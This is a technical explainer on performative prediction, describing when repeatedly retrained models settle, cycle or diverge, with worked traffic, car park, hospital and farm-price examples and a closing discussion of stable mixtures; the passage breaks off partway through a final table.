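# When repeatedly retrained AI models cycle instead of settling, and what that means for oversight

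## The loop of deployment, data collection and retraining

A machine-learning model makes predictions using settings that a training program has fitted to data. Companies retrain many of their models on a schedule because the data become outdated. This happens partly because of the model itself when people act on its predictions, and their reactions to one version become training data for the next. A retraining loop consists of deploying a model, collecting data while it is in use, training the next version on that data, and repeating the process. Some loops settle on a version that further retraining would leave unchanged. Others swing between a few versions, or return close to earlier ones without exactly repeating them.

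The worry behind this is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described, and so invalidate itself. This effect is now called performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace its history from Morgenstern onward in their survey *Performative Prediction*.

Whether a loop settles matters to anyone who approves or supervises the system. A regulator, an auditor or a company's own safety team can test only the current version, but the public will also be affected by later versions that have not been trained yet. How much a test of one version reveals about later ones depends on how the model changes from one retraining to the next, which the testers may not know.

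### A traffic forecast, retrained twice

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran experiments on congestion using a game with two roads from a suburb to a city. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

Suppose an app now publishes a forecast for road A. Its first version was trained on data from a period when 80 percent of drivers took that road, so it forecasts 84 minutes. Many drivers see the forecast and switch to road B, leaving, say, 35 percent on road A. The trip on road A then takes 48 minutes, and the first retraining produces a forecast of 48. Some drivers come back, the share on road A rises to 57.5 percent, and the trip takes 66 minutes. The second retraining produces a forecast of 66. Each version fit its training data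 perfectly but was wrong once drivers could see its forecast.

Only the strength of the drivers' reaction is invented in this example. For every minute the forecast rises above 60, the actual travel time falls half a minute below 60. The feedback coefficient b measures how strongly and in which direction a prediction moves the outcome it predicts, so here b is −0.5. It is negative when predictions are self-defeating and positive when they are self-fulfilling, as when a platform expects people to watch a video, displays it prominently, and so gets it watched. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) writes the average outcome as a part that does not depend on the model plus b times the deployed prediction. For the app, that is 90 − 0.5 × forecast.

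Real navigation services change the traffic they measure. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report an experiment in ten large US cities in which Google Maps steered some trips away from about 100 congested road segments per city. For six months, the altered routing ran on some days and the ordinary routing on others. The altered routing changed the recommended route for under 2 percent of observed trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2 percent. This is good evidence for the half of the loop that runs from model to data, but the experiment did not follow what happened when later models trained on those data.

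A navigation service also contains a faster loop. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) describes how platforms update their recommendations continuously while drivers' choices change the traffic on a similar timescale. Unlike retraining, this kind of rerouting can happen without changing the model's parameters.

### Distribution maps, stable models and best models

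Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the loop its standard mathematical form. Write θ for a model's parameters (for the app, just the number it forecasts). The distribution map is the rule that says which data will arise if someone deploys a given model:

$$\theta \mapsto \mathcal{D}(\theta)$$

For the app, 𝒟(θ) is a travel time of 60 − 0.5(θ − 60) minutes. The definition simplifies by assuming that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whatever came in between, and that people have finished reacting before the data are collected. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that traffic may adjust within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model treats them. They also knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map by deploying real models one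 after another. Most experiments in this field use invented maps or add an invented reaction to real datasets.

Repeated risk minimization is retraining in which each new version is the best fit to the data produced under the previous version:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta \mid \theta_t)$$

Here L(θ | θ_t) is the average loss, a penalty for bad predictions, that a model θ would incur on the data 𝒟(θ_t) produced under version θ_t, and "arg min" picks the parameters that make this average smallest. A stable model (in the literature, "performatively stable") is one that retraining on its own induced data returns unchanged:

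$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta \mid \theta_{PS})$$

The app's stable forecast is 60 minutes, because road A takes 60 minutes when the app publishes that forecast. Economists found in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and varies continuously with the forecast. However, retraining may never reach it.

Stable does not mean best, either. The performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its own influence on the data counts:

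$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta \mid \theta)$$

Unlike with the stable model, θ now appears in both places, so changing the model also changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In one version with numbers filled in, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the published probability of heads. The stable forecast is 0.75, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 is inaccurate, since the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time. But its expected squared error is lower, about 0.183, because publishing it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Plain retraining would move the forecast back to 0.75.

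Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. Checking that a model is stable only requires collecting data while it is in use and seeing whether any other model would fit them better, whereas checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, even though a better one may exist.

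### What the sequence of versions can look like

The table gives six short sequences. The first four use the app, with different reactions from drivers. The last two use textbook rules on numbers between 0 and 1, because a straight-line rule for a single number cannot produce recurrence or chaos.

| Behaviour | Rule for the next version | Versions in order |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 60 − 0.5(θ − 60) | 84, 48, 66, 57, 61.5, 59.25 … |
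| Cycle | 60 − (θ − 60) | 84, 36, 84, 36, 84, 36 … |
| Divergence | 60 − 1.5(θ − 60) | 64, 54, 69, 46.5, 80.25 … |
| Noise around a fixed point | 60 − 0.5(θ − 60) + a random shock | 60, 63, 56.5, 62.8, 54.6, 64.7 … |
| Recurrence | add 0.618…, drop the whole number | 0, 0.618, 0.236, 0.854, 0.472, 0.090 … |
| Chaos | 4θ(1 − θ) | 0.300, 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 … |

A cycle repeats exactly after a fixed number of steps, here two. The stable forecast of 60 still exists in the cycling row, but each new version's forecast lands on the opposite side of it from the last. In the diverging row, each miss is one and a half times as large as the one before. The misses cannot keep growing, because a road in this game always takes between 20 and 100 minutes. Once the forecasts reach those limits, they alternate between 100 and 20, so what looks like divergence near the stable point becomes a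 wider cycle.

The shocks in the noisy sequence were +3, −2, +1, −4 and +2 minutes, and the forecasts went up and down at every step, so anyone shown only six versions could mistake them for a cycle. In a true cycle the starting value still determines the hundredth version, whereas in the noisy loop the effect of each shock halves with every retraining, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. Hardt proves a related result for models that take one small training step per deployment, each from a single random data point. With a fixed step size, he guarantees only that the expected squared distance from the fixed point ends up below a certain bound. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, that distance goes to zero.

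Recurrence means returning arbitrarily close to earlier states again and again without exactly repeating. The fifth rule works like a dial on which 0 and 1 are the same point and each retraining turns the pointer by an irrational fraction (0.618…) of a circle. The pointer comes within 0.09 of its start after five steps, 0.034 after thirteen and 0.013 after thirty-four, but never lands exactly on it. Two such dials that start close together stay close together, whereas under the last rule, which is chaotic, nearby starting values separate. Sequences that start at 0.300 and 0.301 reach 0.448 and 0.719 by the eighth step. Chaotic versions stay within bounds, but a tiny error in measuring one of them ruins any forecast of the later ones.

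### Latest version, time average and regret

In the cycling row, the average forecast over any even number of versions is exactly 60, the stable forecast, but no version in use ever forecasts 60. The latest version's forecast can differ from the average over time whenever retraining keeps changing the model, so a report that gives only the average will make the system look settled.

Trips can take longer when traffic swings between two roads, even if each road carries half the traffic on average. In the two-road game, Ezaki and colleagues show that mean travel time equals 60 + 160 times the average of (share − ½)², where "share" is the fraction of drivers on one road. Deviations in either direction therefore lengthen the mean trip and do not cancel out. If the share alternates between 20 and 80 percent, the mean trip takes 74.4 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated 50 AI agents that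 received no traffic report and knew only their own last five trips. Almost all of them changed roads every day, and the mean trip took 96 minutes. Their groups of human drivers, who did receive reports, stayed near an even split. The AI experiment involved no retraining, but it shows how similar decision-makers can overreact together, which is one way for b to become strongly negative.

Averaging the training data differs from averaging the results because it can stop the cycle. Suppose each version of the app in the earlier example trains on all travel times so far instead of only the newest. After the initial forecast of 84 minutes, road A takes 36, so the next forecast is 36 and the road takes 84. The third forecast is the mean of 36 and 84, which is 60, and the app stays there. Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a similar example in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*,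 where training on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, while training on the full history makes it approach ½.

To score a whole sequence of models, researchers use regret: how much worse the sequence did than the best single fixed model would have done on the same data. Over T rounds,

$$\text{Regret}_T = \big[\ell_1(\theta_1) + \dots + \ell_T(\theta_T)\big] - \min_{\theta}\big[\ell_1(\theta) + \dots + \ell_T(\theta)\big]$$

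where ℓ_t is the loss on the data of round t. Take three rounds of the cycling app and count the loss as minutes of error. The forecasts are 84, 36 and 84, the travel times are 36, 84 and 36, and the total error is 144. A fixed forecast of 36 would have missed those same travel times by 0, 48 and 0. The regret is therefore 144 − 48 = 96 minutes, or 32 per round. A method has "no regret" if the figure per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. For the cycling app it never does.

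Regret compares how well models fit the same recorded data, so it does not measure what would have happened under another model. If the app had published 36 every day, drivers would have crowded onto road A, the trip would have taken 84 minutes, and the forecast would have been wrong by 48 minutes every time. Low regret is still informative about the loop, and Farina and Perdomo use it to construct stable mixtures, which are random choices among several models such that no single model does better on the data the mixture produces.

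### Why the next version differs from the last

A new version can differ from the old one because the old one influenced the data, because the world changed independently, or because developers chose to build it differently. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), a product manager's account of the service, contains examples of all three. Google Maps learns from past traffic and reroutes drivers when it predicts congestion, which changes the traffic it later learns from. The lockdowns of early 2020, which were unrelated to navigation, cut worldwide traffic by up to half. Google then changed the models to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over older ones. That decision also changed how much history each version averages over, and so how the loop behaves, though Lau reports no cycling.

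Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put the model's influence and outside drift into one formula:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

A share α_t of the data in round t comes from a source P_t that the model cannot affect, and the rest comes from the distribution map. Because P_t can change between rounds, there may be no fixed model worth converging to, so Lee and Zrnic measure regret against the stable or optimal model of each round. Hospitals are a less tidy example. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that an ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital uses. A model that flags patients at risk of readmission also changes the records, because staff intervene and prevent some of the readmissions it predicted.

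Changes in outside conditions can produce a cycle by themselves. The earlier app with b = −0.5 settles when conditions are constant. But suppose it is retrained once each school term and once each holiday. If the rule is 90 − 0.5θ in term and 75 − 0.5θ in the holidays, the versions end up alternating between 70 and 40 for as long as terms and holidays alternate. Hardt proves the general result that when outside conditions repeat and the feedback is weak enough for the starting version's influence to fade, the versions approach one repeating sequence.

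This makes it hard to identify the cause of a cycle from a list of versions. Under constant conditions, the feedback coefficient is the ratio of two successive changes. The app's first three forecasts were 84, 48 and 66, and (66 − 48)/(48 − 84) gives the correct −0.5. The same calculation on 70, 40 and 70 gives −1, the value for a loop that cycles without any outside influence. Hardt warns that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback once conditions vary. A direct check is to leave one version in place for a while. If travel times keep alternating under an unchanged forecast, the calendar is contributing to the cycle. Switching between two versions on different days, as Arora and Kreidieh did, also helps separate feedback from outside changes, because those changes then affect both versions.

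In the strict sense, only the model's own influence on its data creates a retraining loop, but developers' decisions can create a wider one. Suppose an update sends traffic past a school, parents complain, and the company penalises small streets in the next version. Commuters then complain about the motorway until someone relaxes the penalty. The product has returned to its old behaviour through the company's responses to complaints rather than through training data. The formulas above do not cover this process, since a distribution map gives the data that follow from a model and leaves out how a product team responds to feedback.

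## One model whose predictions defeat themselves

A loop can fail to settle even with a single model, a single number to predict and no outside changes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model publishes a forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is ½ or more and 1 if it is lower. An app that forecasts whether a small car park will be full works roughly like this. Drivers stay away when it shows "full", leaving the car park empty, and they all come and fill it when it shows "empty".

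Each retraining fits the newest outcome perfectly. A forecast of 0 produces the outcome 1, so the next version forecasts 1, which produces the outcome 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each has the largest possible error.

No stable model exists here. With squared error, the best fit is always the last outcome, so only 0 and 1 could be stable, but forecasting either one produces the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the role of the jump with a drawing argument that goes back to Herbert Simon in 1954. In a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, the diagonal marks where the two agree. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, and at that point the forecast comes true. The threshold rule gives a broken line, which runs along the top of the square as far as ½ and then jumps to the bottom, skipping the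 diagonal.

Retraining also does worse here than keeping a fixed forecast of ½. Every version in the cycle has a squared error of 1, while the fixed forecast would have an error of ¼, the lowest possible. If a model that forecast ½ were retrained, its forecast would change to 0.

Thresholds are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed cut-off, and they cite empirical examples from medicine, education and online search. They call the usual assumption, that models influence data only weakly and smoothly, "patently false in practice". That may be too strong for some systems. One patient's outcome jumps at the cut-off, but a hospital's patients have many different scores, so a small change to the model moves only a few of them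 past it. The average outcome across patients can then change gradually.

### When retraining has to converge

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the influence of the model is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε. If two models differ by a distance r, the data they produce differ by at most εr. The distance between two datasets is the average distance one would have to move the points of the first to obtain the second.
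- Smoothness, β. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ. Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss is a bowl whose slope rises by at least γ per unit everywhere, so it has no flat or straight stretches.

The sensitivity ratio is ρ = εβ/γ. If it is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and every retraining brings the model closer to it:

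$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \rho\,\|\theta_t - \theta_{PS}\|$$

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their two bowls differ by at most βεr at any point. The second bowl's slope is zero at its bottom, so the first bowl's slope there is at most βεr. The first bowl's slope rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from its own bottom, so the two bottoms are at most βεr/γ = ρr apart. Each bottom is the next version of its model, so retraining shrinks the gap between any two models to at most ρ times its size. If one of the two is the stable model, it stays where it is and the other moves towards it.

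For the traffic app with b = −0.5, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so ρ is 0.5. An initial miss of 24 minutes falls below one minute after five retrainings. The theorem depends only on the size of the feedback, not its direction, so it gives the same guarantee for b = 0.5.

Convergence can be too slow to matter. With b = −0.99, the forecasts alternate between too high and too low, and each miss is 1 percent smaller than the last. Shrinking the initial miss to a hundredth of its size takes 459 retrainings, or about 38 years for a company that retrains monthly. An observer would reasonably call this a cycle. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) constructed a problem on which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees, so a sharper analysis cannot improve the general bound.

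The theorem also assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that the versions end up close to the stable model, and only if ρ is below ½. Lee and Zrnic show that if a share α of the data comes from an outside source that the model cannot influence, the ratio falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. A loop with a ratio of 1.2 has no guarantee, but if a quarter of its data comes from outside, the ratio drops to 0.9 and the theorem applies.

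### What goes wrong without each assumption

The threshold example breaks the first condition because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can flip the outcome, which no finite ε can describe. Perdomo and colleagues built further counterexamples for the other conditions, and two of them cycle no matter how weak the model's influence is.

Retraining can cycle when the loss is not strongly convex. Suppose a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it produces the outcome y = 0.1θ, and the loss for the next version is y times the new θ. The stable model is θ = 0. For any other θ, the loss is a sloped straight line, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. Starting at θ = 0.5 gives y = 0.05, so the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 gives y = −0.1, so the best fit is 1, and the versions then alternate between −1 and 1.

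A loss with a sharp kink, which violates smoothness, can behave the same way. In the paper's example, which has the same weak influence of 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5.

Their example for strong influence diverges instead of cycling. The forecast is self-fulfilling, with outcome 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, where the ratio is also 1, each version is one unit higher than the last and no stable model exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that retraining can already fail at a ratio of 1. Above 1, a stable model can still exist, but finding it may be computationally intractable.

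Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation using the credit records of 18,357 people. They assumed that applicants would adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and failed to settle when they were large. In a smaller version with two features, the models visibly oscillated. When the researchers took one training step per deployment instead of refitting fully, the model settled for small adjustments. None of their settings met the condition under which they had proved that this method settles, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

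Neural networks violate strong convexity because their loss, plotted against their weights, is not a single bowl. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires a bowl shape only in the predictions, which common losses have. But it also needs a stricter condition on the data: any kind of case that can occur under one model must be possible under every other. With the original, looser condition on the data, the paper gives an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever.

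### Four runs of a linear loop

These results say when convergence is certain, but they do not describe what happens on the other side of the boundary. Hardt gives an exact rule for loops like the traffic app's, in which the outcome is a fixed part plus b times the forecast. The fixed part is a times s, where s is a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and a is its strength. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty of d times the squared prediction, a standard device called regularization, which pulls predictions towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the next version:

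$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,s + b\,f_t}{1+d}$$

In the table a and s are both 1 and the first version predicts 0.

| b | d | Versions in order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688 … | settles at 0.667 |
| −1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 … | two-step cycle around 0.5 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488, 1.586 … | growing swings around 0.455 |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.667, 0.133, 0.56, 0.219, 0.492 … | settles at 0.370 |

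Each retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b/(1 + d). In the last row that factor is −0.8, so the penalty makes the swings shrink instead of grow. Regularization is normally used to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but in Hardt's analysis it damps the swings between retrainings.

The damping makes the forecast permanently wrong. The last model publishes 0.370, and the outcome stays at 1 − 1.2 × 0.370, or 0.556. The true stable forecast is 0.455. Hardt gives a formula for calculating 0.455 from 0.370 if b is known, and successive versions can reveal b. But if the company publishes 0.455 once and then goes back to retraining without a penalty, every round multiplies any remaining error by 1.2, and an error of 0.01 grows past 0.5 in 22 rounds.

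Smaller updates avoid this problem. If the company moves its forecast only halfway towards the newest outcome each time, with b = −1.2 and no penalty, the versions are 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, which is already very close to the correct stable forecast. Hardt's convergence result for small training steps requires 1 + d − b to be positive, which is true for every negative b. So in the linear case, the swings come from full refits that overshoot, and self-defeating feedback alone does not prevent a loop from settling.

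Keeping some older data also helps. Khorsandi and colleagues train each version on the last two rounds of data together. This leaves the set of stable models unchanged and, under their assumptions, raises the limit on a similar ratio from 1 to about 1.155. They call the improvement modest, but their bound has to cover feedback in both directions, and in Hardt's linear loop the improvement for self-defeating predictions is much larger. At b = −1.2 the versions run 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51, 0.30, 0.52 and settle at 0.455. They settle for any b between −2 and 1. At −2 a cycle returns, now with three steps: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

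### Why a lasting cycle needs a limit

A linear loop that always refits fully to the newest data cycles only if b equals −(1 + d) exactly. The swings die out at −0.99 and grow at −1.01. No real system would stay at that value for long, so the second row of the table is a poor explanation for a cycle that persists. A cycle that survives small changes in the system needs something that pushes the model away from the stable point when it is close and holds it back when it is far away. A threshold does this, as does any response that is steep in the middle and flattens at the ends.

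*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) studies such a response in medicine. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict each patient's risk of emergency admission, and doctors do more for patients with high scores. The next model is trained on the results, and patients who were at high risk now look safe because doctors helped them. If doctors trust the new scores, they do less for them, and the risk comes back. The paper compares this to flu vaccination. A successful campaign makes flu look harmless in the next year's data, which could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

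They proved that when higher scores always lead to more intervention, and more intervention always lowers risk, exactly one score predicts its own result correctly. If the response at that score is steeper than −1, retraining does not converge to it but tends towards an oscillation between two values. An invented rule with this shape is

$$\text{next score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6(\text{score} - 0.5)}}$$

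The self-consistent score is 0.5, where the slope is −1.5. Starting from 0.60, the scores run 0.35, 0.71, 0.23, 0.84, 0.12, 0.91, 0.08 and then alternate between about 0.93 and 0.07. Unlike the linear cycle, this one does not depend on an exact value. Replacing the 6 with a 5 or a 7 changes the two end values, but the scores still alternate.

This theorem assumes a simplified hospital in which each model fits perfectly and uses only the latest round of data, every round starts with new patients, and doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. Liley and colleagues did not report seeing such an oscillation in real scores. They point out that convergence would not solve the medical problem, because a settled score estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it, so a doctor who reads a low score as a reason to do nothing would be making a mistake. One remedy they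 propose is to leave a random group of patients unscored and train only on that group. This removes the feedback, but those patients lose whatever benefit the score brings.

Smaller updates stop the cycling in a linear loop, but not in a loop with a threshold. In the car park example, if each new forecast moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, the forecasts end up alternating between 0.474 and 0.526. They would look almost steady on a chart of model versions, but the two values lie on opposite sides of ½, so the car park is still full one round and empty the next. A monitor that tracks only how much the model changes would miss these swings in occupancy.

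### Strong feedback and the stable signal

Hardt proves that when predictions are self-fulfilling (b is positive), retraining can settle even if the model's influence is far stronger than the signal. It settles whenever the penalty d is greater than b − 1. The model then settles at the stable signal multiplied by a/(1 + d − b), so the predictions are in the right order even though their scale is wrong. For example, if clicks on a platform depend 90 percent on how prominently it displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, a repeatedly retrained model still ranks items by quality. Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained partly on generated text.

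A platform that needs only a ranking can also rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every retraining, which Hardt calls normalization. The direction of the predictions then approaches the direction of the signal for any positive b, unless the two start out exactly opposite. Stronger feedback only slows this down. Each round, the tangent of half the angle between the two directions falls to at most b/(a + b) times its previous value, which is 0.9 times when the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal.

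The theorem assumes that b is not negative, and its conclusion can fail without that assumption. For example, an app might rank beaches by how pleasant they will be, and crowds might then spoil the top ones. If a = 1 and b = −2, and the first ranking follows the signal exactly, retraining gives 1 − 2 = −1 times the signal, which turns the ranking upside down. The next retraining gives 1 + 2 = 3 times the signal, and rescaling restores the original ranking. If the first ranking is slightly off the signal, retraining ends up alternating between two other rankings, each of which agrees with the signal only weakly. No ranking survives retraining unchanged here, because rescaling controls only the size of the predictions and self-defeating feedback changes their direction.

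### Farm prices

Economists studied the same recursion in the 1930s to explain swings in farm prices. Farmers decide how much to plant before they know what price the harvest will fetch, and in the simplest model they rely on last year's price. After a year of high prices they plant a lot, the large harvest pushes the price down, and the next year they plant little. Suppose each extra euro on last year's price makes them grow two more tonnes, and each extra tonne lowers this year's price by 25 cents. Then b is −0.5 and the price settles. If each extra tonne lowers the price by 60 cents, b is −1.2 and the swings grow until something stops them, such as a shortage of land. Economists call this the cobweb model because the path between the supply and demand curves looks like a spider's web. Liley and colleagues draw the same kind of diagram for their risk scores.

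Last year's price corresponds to the deployed forecast, and the planting season corresponds to the delay. The usual objection to the model is that farmers who lose money every second year have good reason to stop relying on last year's price. This objection is weaker for software, because a scheduled retraining job will keep fitting the newest data in the same way until an engineer notices the pattern and changes the procedure.

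### Traffic guidance

Route guidance meets the same conditions, and several traffic models produce swings. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) starts from the fact that the travel times drivers see are always slightly out of date. If everyone picks the road that was fastest a few minutes ago, it may be jammed by the time they reach it. In the model, this overreaction can make traffic unstable, and withholding the information from some drivers can prevent the congestion.

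Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, combined traffic-flow equations with a rule for how drivers switch routes at the next junction. They showed that traffic can swing between two parallel highways indefinitely. Slowing the drivers' reactions stabilises their model, and an app could do this by updating its suggestions less often. This is the same remedy as taking smaller steps in retraining. Both models describe live rerouting, not retraining.

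An older simulation is closer to a retraining loop because it works in rounds. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a program that simulated the city's traffic, moved some trips to whichever routes had been faster, and simulated the traffic again. If two routes were similar, the program could send too many trips to one, then too many to the other. When the researchers saw strong oscillations, they discarded the latest plan and rerouted a smaller share of the trips.

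Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. Bianchin and Pasqualetti cite earlier work that observed oscillating congestion, and they illustrate their own results with highway sensor data. But sensors record how many cars pass and how fast, and rush hours, accidents or traffic lights can also make congestion swing. The Google Maps experiment did not test for swings, and the behavior of human drivers in the two-road game gives some reason to doubt that reports alone cause them. A direct test would vary how often an app updates its suggestions, or how many drivers receive them, and check whether the swings change in size or timing.

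## Keeping several versions in use when no single model is stable

Smaller updates, a penalty or older training data can help a loop settle if a stable model exists. The car park app has no stable model, because its outcome jumps at a forecast of ½. If the data change gradually with the model, the loss is bowl-shaped and the parameters have upper and lower limits, then a stable model exists, but a company may have no practical way of finding it.

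*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that this difficulty begins abruptly when the sensitivity ratio passes 1. Up to and including 1, an algorithm can find a stable model efficiently, even where plain retraining oscillates forever. Above 1, finding one is PPAD-complete, even with squared error and data that depend linearly on the parameters.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so that the points form separate chains and loops. If we know where a chain starts, we know it must also have an end, but with 2¹⁰⁰ points, following the arrows there could take longer than the age of the universe. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would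 give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone, is also PPAD-complete.

The result is conditional, because nobody has proved that these problems have no fast method. It is also about worst cases. The linear loop with b = −1.2, for example, has a ratio of 1.2 but settles easily with smaller updates. The difficulty also depends on the tolerated error. With two parameters, the paper proves hardness only if the answer must be accurate to very many digits. With many parameters that affect one another, even a coarser answer can be hard to find. In the paper's construction for many parameters, hard cases appear at ratios no higher than 1 + ε/0.0147, where ε is the tolerated error. For an error of 0.001, that bound is about 1.07. At ratios closer to 1, an efficient method may still exist.

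The limits on the parameters matter too. Hardt shows that without them, finding the stable model of a linear loop only requires solving a system of linear equations. If every parameter has to stay between 0 and 1, some may end up at 0 or 1. Once you know which ones are at which limit, you can find the rest by solving linear equations. But each parameter can be at 0, at 1 or in between, so 20 parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

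The paper also contains a lower bound that does not depend on any unproved assumption. Suppose a company can learn about its loop only by deploying a model and seeing which model retraining returns. Then for some loops with a ratio just above 1, the number of deployments it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method it uses. The proof hides a hard problem inside the loop. Take any rule T that turns a model x into another model T(x), and suppose that deploying x leads to the next version

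$$(1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,T(x)$$

With a small λ, each retraining moves the model only slightly and the ratio stays close to 1. Yet finding a stable model, meaning a point where T(x) = x, can take exponentially many evaluations of T, as mathematicians proved in 1989. The construction in their proof allows curved rules, unlike the one behind the PPAD result, which uses straight-line rules.

### Choosing among versions at random

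Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting the company keep several versions and choose among them at random. In symbols, a random choice μ among models is a stable mixture, up to a gap ε, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,L(\theta\mid\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,L(\theta'\mid\theta)+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the average loss when each version in the mixture is tested on the data it produced. The right side includes the average loss when a single rival model θ′ is tested on all of those data. No rival could lower the average loss on these data by more than ε. If ε is close to zero, the company has no reason to replace the mixture with a retrained model.

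Farina and Perdomo's example is a school department that offers extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. For each student, the department would draw one model from the mixture, and the student's result would depend on that model's prediction. Drawing a model separately for each student works if students do not affect each other. Drivers compete for the same spaces, so the car park app would have to draw one version per day and use it for everyone.

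Mixing versions is not enough by itself. An equal mixture of 0 and 1, the two forecasts between which the car park app alternated, has a loss of 1. Half of the resulting data are zeros and half are ones, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 on them, which leaves a gap of 0.75. With an equal mixture of 0.49 and 0.51, the car park still fills on half the days, but the mixture's loss is 0.26. The best constant forecast is still 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the gap falls to 0.01.

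### Why low regret is enough

Farina and Perdomo prove that a company can find such mixtures by running any low-regret learner and then giving equal weight to every version it deployed. Their proof has four steps.

1. Run the learner for T rounds. In round t it deploys θ_t, and data then arrive from 𝒟(θ_t). Standard low-regret methods keep their guarantee even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model, so it does no harm that the data react to the model.
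2. Give each of the T versions a weight of 1/T. The mixture's loss is then the average of L(θ_t | θ_t) over all rounds, and a rival's loss is the average of L(θ′ | θ_t).
3. These are expected losses, whereas regret uses the data that happened to arrive. But each round's data are a fresh draw from 𝒟(θ_t), made after the learner has committed to θ_t. Chance favours neither θ_t nor a rival chosen in advance, so the differences between recorded and expected losses average out to zero.
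4. On average, then, a rival's advantage over the mixture equals its advantage on the recorded data, and that is at most the total regret divided by T.

None of these steps uses any property of the distribution map, so the theorem holds even if the data jump at a threshold or the model's influence on them is arbitrarily strong. Farina and Perdomo also prove a version that holds with high probability for a single run, with an extra error term that shrinks as T grows.

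Retraining on all past data is a low-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. Its gap after T rounds is at most a constant times (log T + 1)/T. Gradient descent, which takes one small training step per deployment, also works when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, though the bound on its gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T.

### The car park with a longer memory

The table compares retraining on the latest outcome with retraining on all past outcomes. As in Farina and Perdomo, a forecast of exactly ½ fills the car park. In the version described earlier, that forecast empties the car park, and the later forecasts approach ½ from below instead of from above.

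| Round | Forecast, latest data | Loss | Forecast, all data | Outcome, all data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | full | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | empty | 1 |
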